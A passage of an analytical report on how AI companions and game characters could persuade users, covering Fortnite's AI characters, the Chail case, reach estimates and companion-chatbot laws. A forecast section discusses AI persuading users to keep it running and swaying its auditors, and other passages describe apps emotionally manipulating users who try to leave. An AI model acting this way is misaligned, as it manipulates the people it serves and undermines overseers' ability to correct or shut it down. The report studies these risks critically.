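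The broader claim could not have been true in 2004, when an Army survey found that only 29% of people aged 16 to 24 had heard of or seen the game, according to Government Executive (2005). The game may have become better known by 2008, and the two 30% figures could be a coincidence. But it seems at least as likely that someone left out the words about a favourable view when repeating the number from an earlier report.

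The 29% is a good result for a recruitment campaign, since only 13% had heard of or seen the Army's NASCAR racing team. But it measures awareness, and people can hear of a game without liking the Army more.

An informal survey of recruits at Fort Benning, Georgia, comes closer to measuring enlistment. About 60% said they had played the game more than five times a week, and 4% said they had joined specifically because of it, according to PR Watch's *"America's Army" Boosts Army Recruiting*. The game's own developers ran the survey, while the Army was also offering signing bonuses of up to $40,000.

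The 60% is weak evidence that the game recruited anyone, because people who already want to be soldiers are more likely to play a game about soldiers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of 10,000 young people are keen on the Army. Half of them play the game, and 20% enlist whether or not they play. Of the other 9,000, 10% play the game, and 1% enlist whether or not they play. Then 109 of the 1,400 players enlist (7.8%), compared with 181 of the 8,600 non-players (2.1%). Players are nearly four times as likely to enlist, even though the game had no effect on enlistment.

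The figure of four in 100 is more believable because those recruits were explaining their own decision, though people often misjudge their own reasons. To find the game's causal effect, the Army would have had to promote it to a random half of a group and compare enlistment between the halves. No such trial appears to have been published.

### The same facts in an essay, a chat and a game

Alavi and colleagues compared the formats by dividing 43 people between an essay, a chatbot and the text game. The topic was either recycling or public transport, and each format presented the same five arguments and supporting facts. Afterwards, participants said whether their views had changed, and a day later they took a short quiz.

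| Result | Essay | Chatbot | Text game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic seems more important than before | 29% | 79% | 14% |
| Stronger belief that the action works | 57% | 69% | 36% |
| Stronger intention to act | 29% | 29% | 21% |
| How convincing the arguments were (out of 5) | 3.92 | 4.08 | 3.38 |
| Trust in the information (out of 5) | 3.50 | 3.64 | 3.27 |
| Correct quiz answers (out of 5) | 2.07 | 2.93 | 2.60 |

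Of these differences, only the chatbot's lead on importance was statistically significant. The paper emphasizes that game players thought they had learned less than essay readers but scored higher on the quiz. The difference in scores could easily be due to chance, since each group had only 14 or 15 people.

The game may have done badly because it seemed unrealistic. Seven of its players raised doubts about realism, compared with four people in the chatbot group and none in the essay group. Some complained that every choice turned out well. Players also typed only about 41 words on average while reading nearly 1,900, whereas chatbot users typed 150 and read 534. People who mostly pick from a menu have less reason to put an argument into their own words.

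This was also a weak test of procedural rhetoric, because the game relied on documents and dialogue more than on its rules to make its argument. A game in which the player runs the city's transport budget and sees traffic get better or worse as a result might be more persuasive. Most participants already recycled or used public transport often, which left little room for any format to change their intentions.

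### How an AI game character works

Fortnite is an online game in which players fight to be the last survivors or visit "islands" that other users have built. Its maker, Epic Games, gives those creators tools for adding AI characters that talk to players aloud. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) gives the example of a character whom the player must convince before the city gates will open.

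1. The creator writes a persona prompt, a description of who the guard is and how he talks, and adds facts he should know.
2. During play, the game adds its current state to the prompt, such as the player's level.
3. The player speaks. The language model receives the audio along with the prompt, the facts and what has happened so far in the session.
4. The model writes the guard's reply. It can also produce a structured output, a value that the game's code can read, such as "admit" or "refuse".
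5. Safety filters check that the reply fits Epic's rules, and a second model turns it into speech.
6. If the value is "admit", the game opens the gates.

The structured output lets the conversation with the guard change what happens in the game. In this example the player does the persuading, but a creator could just as easily have the character persuade the player. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* includes a sample character called Mr. Buttons, a mysterious cosmic entity who tries to convince players to press a button. Epic suggests that creators could add a prompt for when a player tries to leave the room without pressing it.

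That is a harmless joke about a button, and leaving the room is part of the game. But a creator could use the same trigger when a player leaves a shop without buying anything, and the character would then resemble the AI companions that try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye.

### From Darth Vader to everyone's characters

Fortnite's first famous AI character was Darth Vader, the Star Wars villain. Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) announced on 16 May 2025 that players could recruit him and take turns asking him about the Force or their strategy. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his lines, and an ElevenLabs model voiced them as James Earl Jones, who had died the year before. Jones's family had agreed to the use of his voice. Disney said that players under 13, or under their country's age of digital consent if that was higher, needed a parent's permission.

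LeBlanc (2025) reports in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Complaint Against Epic Games* that players soon got Vader to swear and use slurs. Epic quickly patched the swearing, according to Tubefilter. Within days the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the US labour board. The union accepted that actors and their estates may license digital voices, but objected that an Epic-owned company had replaced performers' work without notice or bargaining.

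Epic built the Vader character itself. Since 30 July 2026, ordinary creators have also been able to publish islands with their own AI characters, according to Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026). They can invent a character or use one of 36 Fortnite characters with ready-made voices. Creators can earn payouts based on engagement, which gives them a reason to make characters that hold players' attention. Epic also promised them analytics on how players engage with the conversations, which would help them see what works.

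Roblox, a platform for user-made games, offers similar tools for generating character dialogue and converting text to speech. Creators must pass all generated text through Roblox's filter. According to Roblox's *Introducing Text Generation API*, creators are not responsible for abusive replies from Roblox's own model unless they programmed or prompted it to break the rules. Under Roblox's *Games with Generative AI*, creators who use another company's model are responsible for all of its output.

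### What the characters may remember and promote

AI characters in Fortnite keep no memory of a player after a round ends, so they cannot build up the kind of history that Ada has with Karol. Epic doesn't store players' audio, and it keeps a transcript only when a player reports a character, according to Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*. The island can still log what players do, as most games do, and a creator can put some of that data into the character's prompt.

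Roblox requires a label that keeps out users under 18 on any game whose AI characters remember players between sessions, or whose main purpose is open-ended conversation with an AI. Players must also see a notice throughout the conversation that they are talking to an AI. Since memory made little difference to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial, restricting it may do more to limit the intimate records kept about players than to prevent them from becoming attached to characters. The restriction on open-ended chat is better aimed at preventing attachment.

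Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) prohibit AI characters that act as romantic partners or give medical or mental-health guidance. They also prohibit islands from asking players to join or donate to a real religion, political organisation or military organisation, so an island could not openly recruit for the Army as *America's Army* did. This rule does not cover opinions, but a broader ban on political advocacy applies to islands that want a place in Fortnite's Sponsored Row.

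The rules are looser on selling. Creators may accept sponsorship if they disclose it as the law requires, but their islands must not contain product claims, prices or directions to go somewhere outside Fortnite. AI characters do not yet work on brand islands. On other islands, creators can sell in-game items, and the rules on AI conversations do not prohibit characters from recommending them.

Suppose a Fortnite island sells boots that make players run faster. Its creator could tell an AI guard when a player has just lost a race and instruct it to bring up the boots. The sales pitch would have to be accurate, but models pushed to be more persuasive tend to make more false claims, and Epic would have no transcript to check unless somebody complained. There is no evidence that any creator has done this.

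### Does fiction lower people's guard?

People following a story don't expect a sales pitch, so they may not stop to argue with one. U.S. Army and the MOVES Institute's *America's Army PC Game Vision and Realization* describes a similar idea, giving the game makers' philosophy as "to suspend disbelief through immersion". In a chapter of the book by de la Hera and colleagues, three designers go further and argue that a game persuades better when its message is woven into the play instead of being the obvious point. If they are right, players are least likely to notice the most effective attempts at persuasion.

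The obvious reply is that players know they are playing. Nobody takes Mr. Buttons for a real expert on buttons, and the players who taught Vader to swear were treating him as a toy. The doubts about realism in Alavi and colleagues' study are better evidence, because the same facts were, if anything, less persuasive when presented in a story.

But this discount may not last. Alavi and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Markus Appel and Tobias Richter, which found that the persuasive effects of fictional stories increase over time. People might remember a claim after forgetting that it came from a story. Alavi and colleagues asked about attitudes only straight after the session, so their study could not have detected a later increase.

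The discount should also depend on what the character is talking about. Karol has good reason to doubt a fantasy guard's views on bus fares, but much less reason to doubt its advice about boots. Although he would buy the boots with real money, they are part of the game and really would make him faster in it. Fiction may therefore protect players fairly well against political messages but hardly at all against in-game sales, which are the more likely use.

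Nobody appears to have tested this with the characters now in popular games. The text game comes closest, since a language model wrote its characters' dialogue, but it had 15 players, no voices and sessions of about 13 minutes. A platform could learn much more by selling the same boots through a menu, a character with scripted lines, and an AI character. If it assigned players to these at random, the difference in sales between the two characters would show what the AI added, and refund requests would give some idea of how many buyers regretted the purchase.

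## Who could use these platforms for influence, and how far it would reach

Persuasive power matters only if someone has a reason to use it and access to the platforms. The argument's fifth premise is that some actor has both, and its sixth is that the platforms reach enough people for small effects to add up. The evidence for the fifth premise is strong for actors who want to sell something, but it weakens as the aims become more political.

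### The company that runs the app

The operator of a companion app wants to sell subscriptions and can use the character to do so without anyone's permission. The operator writes the character's instructions, holds the chat logs and can test any wording on a random half of its users. Replika, for example, has talked of upgrading to the pro version "together". *Playing Games with My Heart* examined the interfaces of five popular companion apps and found that dark patterns and game-like rewards were common.

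The operator may also know who its heaviest users are. *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report by the American consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a business-school case study in which Replika's internal research found that heavy users were often struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, terminal illness, divorce or the loss of a job. Replika considered becoming a mental-health app but decided against it, and its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, spoke of the health and publicity risks of "catering to people on the edge". This does not show that Replika targeted those users, but a company that sells most to its most devoted customers may be selling to its most troubled ones without intending to.

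This kind of influence is fairly easy to notice. Users see the price and complain about it, and any researcher can open an account.

### Advertisers

An advertiser has to buy access from the operator, which decides how much a sponsor may influence the conversation. General-purpose assistants have gone furthest in selling this access. More than 100,000 advertisers ran campaigns on ChatGPT in the eight months after it began showing ads, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model works out what the user wants over several turns of conversation before the system runs an auction and places an ad.

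OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in September 2026. Users who click on an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. Because the agent can persuade them through conversation, it is closer to the chatbot that sold books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment than to a banner ad. These users have at least chosen to talk to a sponsored agent, unlike the user in Burtell and Woodside's example, whose virtual partner suggests a restaurant that has paid for the mention.

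Users probably would not expose a hidden arrangement. When the book-selling chatbot had instructions to conceal its aim, only 15% of participants reported any bias. But paid recommendations produce contracts and invoices, and a former employee or rival advertiser might well disclose the arrangement.

### A new owner

Whoever buys a platform gets everything its operator had, including conversations that users began under the previous operator's promises. The pending sale of Character.AI shows how this access can change hands, but it isn't evidence that the buyer wants to use it for influence. Most buyers want to make their money back and will behave much like the previous operator. A buyer with a political cause would be more worrying because it might accept a financial loss.

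A clumsy change to a chatbot's instructions would be obvious. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Users spotted the problem quickly because the replies were public and off-topic. Similar influence would be harder to spot in a companion app, because a companion talks to each user in private and could wait until the user mentioned the election.

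### Governments

A government might want to build loyalty at home, suppress discussion of certain subjects, or sway another country's election. It can reach users by owning a product, as the US Army did with *America's Army*, although the Army openly put its name on the game.

Legal orders can also change how companions behave. Italy's order against Replika in 2023 led the company to remove erotic role-play for users everywhere. A government with worse motives could apply similar pressure. Users would notice a sudden change, as Replika's users did, but might not learn who had asked for it.

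Content rules are a slower and more public means of influence. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require its output to uphold "core socialist values", which limits the views a companion can express even if no official reads its chats. *Risks from AI persuasion* reports that the Communist Party's propaganda department had published plans to use AI for "thought management", including personalised content, but plans are weak evidence of what a government has managed to do.

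Foreign governments may not need access to a platform to influence what it tells users. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

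Candidates can use the same method legitimately. After Dustin Lloyd, who was running for Missouri's state legislature, published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, chatbots gave fuller accounts of him, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). This works on assistants that draw on the web, but there is less opportunity to influence a companion that mostly discusses the user's day. DiResta (2026) also points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it remains uncertain whether foreign campaigns that use AI change public opinion.

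### Influence that nobody intended: the Chail case

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in a private part of the grounds of Windsor Castle. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he told an officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He had been talking to a Replika companion named Sarai for three weeks. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out the order of events.

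| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms a plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika |
| 5 December | He tells Sarai he is an assassin and asks if she still loves him |
| 11 December | Sarai tells him that his purpose is to live |
| 22 December | He asks whether he could act earlier than planned, and Sarai reassures him |
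| 24 December | Sarai says she would never let him die, but agrees they will be united in death |

Dr Brown, the psychiatrist treating Chail, considered him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. Professor Blackwood, a psychiatrist instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive replies may have reinforced Chail's intentions. Chail said the prospect of joining Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive.

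Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by the day of the attack and believed he was communicating with an angel through the app, but that he had formed the plan before he became psychotic and still bore significant responsibility. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, and a further five years on licence.

Replika therefore cannot have given Chail the idea or led him to buy the crossbow. The court did not decide whether he would have gone to Windsor without Replika, and his history doesn't show whether he would have. He had seen or heard imaginary figures since childhood, and he said they had encouraged him too.

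The chatbot may also have helped to stop him. Chail told police that he gave himself up because he remembered Sarai's messages saying that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. The extracts fit a chatbot designed to give affectionate, agreeable replies at every turn, without consistent guidance on what he should do. It could have influenced him in these ways without anyone at Replika intending it.

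Milder versions may be common. In a survey of Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much and 15% said it sometimes made them feel less in touch with reality, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). The survey did not check these impressions against what the chatbots had written.

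### A forecast: AI with aims of its own

A companion could also persuade its users in pursuit of an aim its developers did not intend. Nobody appears to have documented this, so it is a forecast. It could happen because training can produce behaviour nobody chose, such as the manipulation that emerged in experiments with simulated users, and because a system with almost any aim would do better if people helped it and did not switch it off. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that persuasion is a natural thing for AI to learn, since conversations are short and feedback on them is plentiful.

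Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could sway the people responsible for auditing it. Barnes guessed that persuasion across society would play a significant part in about a quarter of the catastrophes that misaligned AI might cause.

Attached users can already affect what happens to a model. Public Citizen recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, people who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers. There is no sign that GPT-4o tried to bring this about, but such users would be useful to a system that was trying to stay in service.

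Sceptics can reply that an AI that can plan over months would have quicker routes to power than befriending users. Barnes partly agrees, since she expects manipulation to be only one of such a system's tools, and perhaps not the most important. A companion app also looks like a poor base for seeking power, because its conversations are separate from one another, few of its users make important decisions, and the operator can replace the model overnight.

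Separate conversations limit a model's influence less than it seems, because copies of one model share the same training and could all push in the same direction without communicating. That would also make them easier to catch, since a consistent slant across thousands of chats should show up in the logs if somebody looked for it.

### An illustration of reach

The sixth premise depends on multiplication. The number of people who change their position is

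users × share who hear the message × share of those who change × share of the change that lasts.

Suppose an app has 12 million monthly users, as Character.AI once had. If a quarter of them hear a message and 2% of those change their position, that makes 12,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 60,000 people, before any of them change back. Both percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured either on a companion app.

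The 2% is at least plausible. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with a chatbot raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, and that the effect fell to about 5 points a month later. They also asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Applying the median to the 13-point effect gives 1.8 points, which is close to the 2%. However, the experts were judging unskippable video ads, not companions.

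The next table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed. The effect ranges from the experts' lowest answer to their highest. The lowest figure for how much of the effect lasts comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up after five to ten months.

| Assumption | Range | People who change position |
|---|---|---|
| Share who hear the message | 10% to 100% | 24,000 to 240,000 |
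| Share of those who change | 0.13% to 7.8% | 3,900 to 234,000 |
| Share of the change that lasts | 15% to 100% | 9,000 to 60,000 |

When the persuader runs the app, the estimate depends most on the assumed size of the effect. Varying that assumption changes the estimate by a factor of 60, compared with 10 for exposure and about 7 for decay. The operator can decide how many users hear the message, but not how many of them agree. The estimate is about 230 people with all three assumptions at their lowest and about 940,000 with all three at their highest, so the figure of 60,000 is very uncertain.

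For an outsider, exposure is the bigger problem. Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If the same share of 12 million people listened, the 60,000 would fall to about 2,100.

Access to an app's users would therefore save a campaign a lot of money. In an earlier test without the dollar, each conversation cost $3.68, and all but about five cents of that went on finding somebody to talk to. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video ads. But they assumed that ads keep only 1% of their survey effect in real life, while chatbots keep all of it. With the experts' median of 14%, the ads would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter:

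$0.05 per view ÷ 0.007 = $7.14,

where 0.007 is 14% of the five-point effect that remained after a month. A companion's operator, with nobody to recruit, would pay about five cents per conversation. If the conversation also kept 14% of its effect, the cost would again be about $7. On these figures, a campaign gains little by using a companion instead of an ordinary ad, unless the companion is more persuasive than a chatbot people have just met. That is the claim about attachment that nobody has properly tested.

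Buying an app for this purpose would be expensive. At $32 million, roughly the winning bid for Character.AI's platform, each of the 60,000 changed minds would cost over $530. However, the buyer would still own the business and could try to influence its users again.

### What would get in the way

A secret campaign could leak, because somebody has to write the instructions and other employees may read them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced the average shift in their attitudes from about 13 points to 6.3. People who were told this did not leave the conversation sooner, and they wrote slightly more. Exposure would therefore weaken such a campaign but not necessarily end it, although a companion's users might feel more betrayed than people in a survey did.

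Campaigns that are open about what they are doing risk public disapproval. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge descriptions of political outreach. People considered outreach less acceptable, and trusted the organisation behind it less, when it openly aimed to persuade them. They also judged outreach more harshly when it came from AI instead of a human campaigner. The participants only imagined the contact, so they might mind it less from a character they liked.

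This gives a campaign good reason to hide. But the book-selling chatbot persuaded fewer people when it had to conceal its aim, though the effect was still large.

Even devoted users can leave. Character.AI once claimed 20 million monthly users, according to Public Citizen, but had 12 million by the time of its bankruptcy. Nothing suggests that persuasion drove them away, but a companion that kept bringing up housing policy would probably lose some users faster.

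People who stay on a platform also hear from friends, family, the news and, in many cases, other chatbots. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that, among Americans who use AI socially, 47% regularly use two or more chatbots. Competing messages should weaken a public campaign, since opponents can answer it, but they are less effective against a private one that opponents don't know about.

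Influencing an election is harder still, because each vote counts only where it is cast. If a third of the 12 million users live in the United States, about 20,000 of the 60,000 changed minds would be there. That is about 46 people in each of the 435 congressional districts, and some of them would be too young to vote. The operator knows roughly where its users are, so it could concentrate on one important state. But a state with 3% of the American users would have 120,000 of them, and even if the message reached them all, persuading 2% would change only 2,400 minds, which could decide only a very close race.

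Controlling several apps would extend influence, but the market is fragmented. *Playing Games with My Heart* cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. A geographically scattered audience is much less of a problem for sellers, because a subscription is worth the same whichever state the buyer lives in.

### Why not use ChatGPT?

Anyone who wanted to influence people through AI companionship might do better with a general-purpose assistant. Kirk and colleagues surveyed the participants in their main UK trial and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of those, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT (about 22% of the whole sample) and only 5% had used a dedicated companion (under 2% of the sample).

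The gap may be smaller than this. In another survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20.2% of people said they had ever used an AI companion, for example on Replika or Character.AI. Nearly a third of them had used one only once or twice, but about 9% of the whole sample used one at least weekly. The results may differ partly because this survey asked about lifetime use instead of use over a year, and people may also disagree about what counts as a companion.

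Companion apps and general-purpose assistants also overlap in how people use them. *Digital Companionship* (2025) studied users of ChatGPT and Replika and found that people often moved between emotional and practical uses of the same system. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) scanned 110 companion platforms but concluded that general-purpose tools dominated parasocial relationships with AI.

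Assistants also have far more users overall. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion a week for ChatGPT, so the earlier assumptions of a quarter and 2% would produce 6 million changed minds instead of 60,000. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that 13% of eligible voters used chatbots to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a related experiment, using AI improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did, so ordinary use seems fairly harmless, but the experiment did not test a chatbot instructed to favour one side.

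Dedicated companions have two possible advantages. Their users may be more attached, and they spend a lot of time on the app. Public Citizen cites an average of up to 93 minutes a day on Character.AI. But in Kirk and colleagues' sample, nearly 14 people had sought companionship from a general-purpose assistant for each person who had used a dedicated app. A message that reached equal shares of both groups would have to be nearly 14 times as effective on the companion users to change as many minds. A smaller company may also attract less scrutiny than OpenAI, which would make a companion app more useful to someone who mainly wanted to avoid being caught.

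## What the law requires of companion apps and games

Anyone who runs a companion app, whatever their motive, must follow rules on what the app discloses, how it treats children and what it does with personal data. Most of these rules are new, and most of the new ones protect only minors. Very few deal with what a chatbot may try to make an adult believe.

U.S. states have written nearly all of the country's laws on companion chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's legislative commission on technology and science, found that Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, although the House had approved one bill. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, which led several states to focus on minors.

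### Telling users that they are talking to AI

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states that had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

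| Provision | States with it | Notable differences |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to AI | All 12 | Washington also requires companies to stop chatbots expressly claiming to be human |
| Detect suicidal talk and refer the user to help | All 12 | Oregon requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if the user continues |
| Give minors extra protection | 10 (not New York or Rhode Island) | Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably harm them in listed ways |
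| Exempt narrow uses, such as a limited game feature | 11 (not Hawaii) | The exact exemptions vary |

California and New York have each passed a second, stricter law since that count, so the number of states is still twelve. State attorneys general usually enforce these laws, though JCOTS warns that many have too few staff. California's first law, SB 243, also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025).

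SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion apps to tell adults they are talking to AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. For *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips asked some Character.AI characters in November 2026 whether they were human, and one playing Oscar Wilde replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". Wilde died in 1900, so few people would believe this, and SB 243 might not require a notice. Washington's rule has no such test. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious.

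These notices help people who are confused about whether they are talking to software. Karol has always known that his companion, Ada, is software, but he doesn't know who chose her opinions. In one experiment, telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them roughly halved its effect, but Tobey and colleagues' comparison mentions no state that requires such a disclosure.

### New York's twelve banned features

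New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, regulates how chatbots behave. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, including general-purpose assistants. Including assistants matters because far more people seek companionship from them than from dedicated apps. The law exempts customer service chatbots, a business's internal systems, and research and technical tools that cannot discuss anything else.

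According to the text in New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), companies may not give anyone they know to be under 18 a chatbot with features that:

1. suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character;
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
3. offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals;
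4. flatter the user;
5. raise the user's emotions unprompted;
6. use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before;
7. deceive minors about its being a machine without feelings;
8. simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general bans by regulation;
9. promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse;
10. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help;
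11. put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails;
12. produce sexually explicit material.

A company must also check that a user is an adult before providing any of these features. It can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. After the check, it must delete the information unless another law requires the company to keep it.

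The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, compensation for users, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law gives users no right to sue.

### One goodbye, sent to two people

Suppose a 16-year-old in New York tells a companion app she is going to bed, and it replies, "Leaving already? I'll be so lonely, and you said yesterday that nobody else listens to you." The farewell study found this kind of emotional neglect in real apps. If the company knows her age, the message probably matches five of the banned features.

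| Part of the message | Features it probably matches |
|---|---|
| "I'll be so lonely" | Human emotions (1), an emotional appeal (3), deception about having feelings (7) |
| "You said yesterday" | Personal information from an earlier session (6) |
| The message as a whole | An implied personal relationship (2) |

The law does not define a single violation. If each message counts as one, a thousand such goodbyes could cost the company $25 million.

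Now suppose Ada sends the same message to Karol, who is 19 and lives in New York. If the company has checked his age by an approved method, the new law allows the message. If it hasn't, the message is unlawful even though Karol is an adult, because the company must check a user's age before providing these features. This gives companies a strong reason to check everyone's age, but once Karol has passed the check, the law does nothing to protect him from messages that make him feel guilty.

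The list could also miss the tactic that worked best in the farewell study, a reply such as "Before you go, there's one more thing," because it claims no feelings and makes no obvious emotional appeal. The ban on putting engagement ahead of safety applies only if the reply overrides a safety guardrail. The attorney general could cover such replies by regulation, but only by treating them as simulated companionship or as deceptive.

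### California's duties towards children

California's second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, deals with that reply more directly. Companies that allow children to use their companions must take reasonable measures to stop the companions from discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). They must also take reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, flattering excessively or encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. Companions also must not ask for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

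California's "reasonable measures" standard is less strict than New York's. A company that had trained and tested its chatbot carefully might escape liability in California for a single manipulative response to a user's goodbye, while New York's definition covers a feature that produces a banned output "at any point".

Some of SB 1119's limits apply regardless of what the chatbot writes. By default, children's accounts will have no push notifications and no lasting memory of earlier conversations. The memory rules will be somewhat looser from age 16. Use will stop after one hour in a session or two hours in a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

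Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies must either establish each user's age or treat everyone as a child. Phone operating systems will send apps an age bracket, so many users will not have to prove their age to each app. Websites will need another method, and California's proposed rules do not accept a user's own statement of age. Companies that exclude children escape most of the law's other duties. The law, like New York's, probably covers some general-purpose chatbots because it defines a companion by its capabilities rather than its marketing.

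Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, it deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, such as a break reminder every three hours. Most of the replacement duties start on 1 July, which seems to leave children with less protection for six months.

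The other weakness is in the independent audits, which companies must complete by 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. If Replika's 500,000 reported subscribers each paid $70 a year, Replika would earn about $35 million. The audits will apply to the largest assistants but probably not to most dedicated companion apps.

The other states' laws are generally less detailed. Tobey and colleagues found that several require companies to prevent chatbots from using points or rewards to prolong minors' use, or from discouraging minors from seeking help from adults. Most apply only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia require companies to make a reasonable effort to estimate age, though Georgia's requirement is proportional to the risk of sexually explicit content.

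### Personal data

At least in Europe, the law protects adults' data much more strongly than it protects them from apps that make them feel guilty for saying goodbye. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers people of all ages and requires companies to have a recognised legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. The conditions are stricter for information about health, sex life and political opinions.

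Italy's data-protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in April 2025. *AI*, a summary published by the European Data Protection Board, gives three main grounds. Until 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for using personal data, and its privacy policy was inadequate. It also had no age checks, even though it said minors could not use the service. The authority found the age checks Luka added later were still deficient, and it reserved the right to investigate separately how the company used data throughout the life of its AI model.

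None of those grounds concerned emotional influence. A company with a valid legal basis, a clear privacy policy and good age checks could have given its companion the same personality. Data law can still limit persuasion, because a companion with no record of Karol's debts cannot bring them up.

California's SB 1119 bans companies from selling what they learn about children through a companion, or from using it for anything beyond the service except safety and legal needs. Companies may not use personal information from a child's chats to target advertisements, but they may show an advertisement related to a product interest the child expressed in the current session. If a teenager asks about running shoes, the company may show her an advertisement for them, but it may not use her request to build a profile of her.

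Laws like these also bind a company's successors. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, the states objected that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Manipulation as such

No U.S. federal law bans manipulation in general. The closest is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and protects adults as well as children. In January 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP) and two other groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Replika. They alleged that its marketing and design were deceptive and that its advertisements targeted vulnerable people (TJLP, 2025). The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint.

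In September 2025 the FTC began a broader study of AI companions, voting 3–0 to order seven companies to provide information, including how they use what people tell their chatbots. According to JCOTS, the seven were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, so Replika's maker was not among them. In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the report was still to come and would inform the agency's enforcement. No report appears to have followed by early December.

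The FTC has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes an inquiry into safety incidents, which has little to do with companionship.

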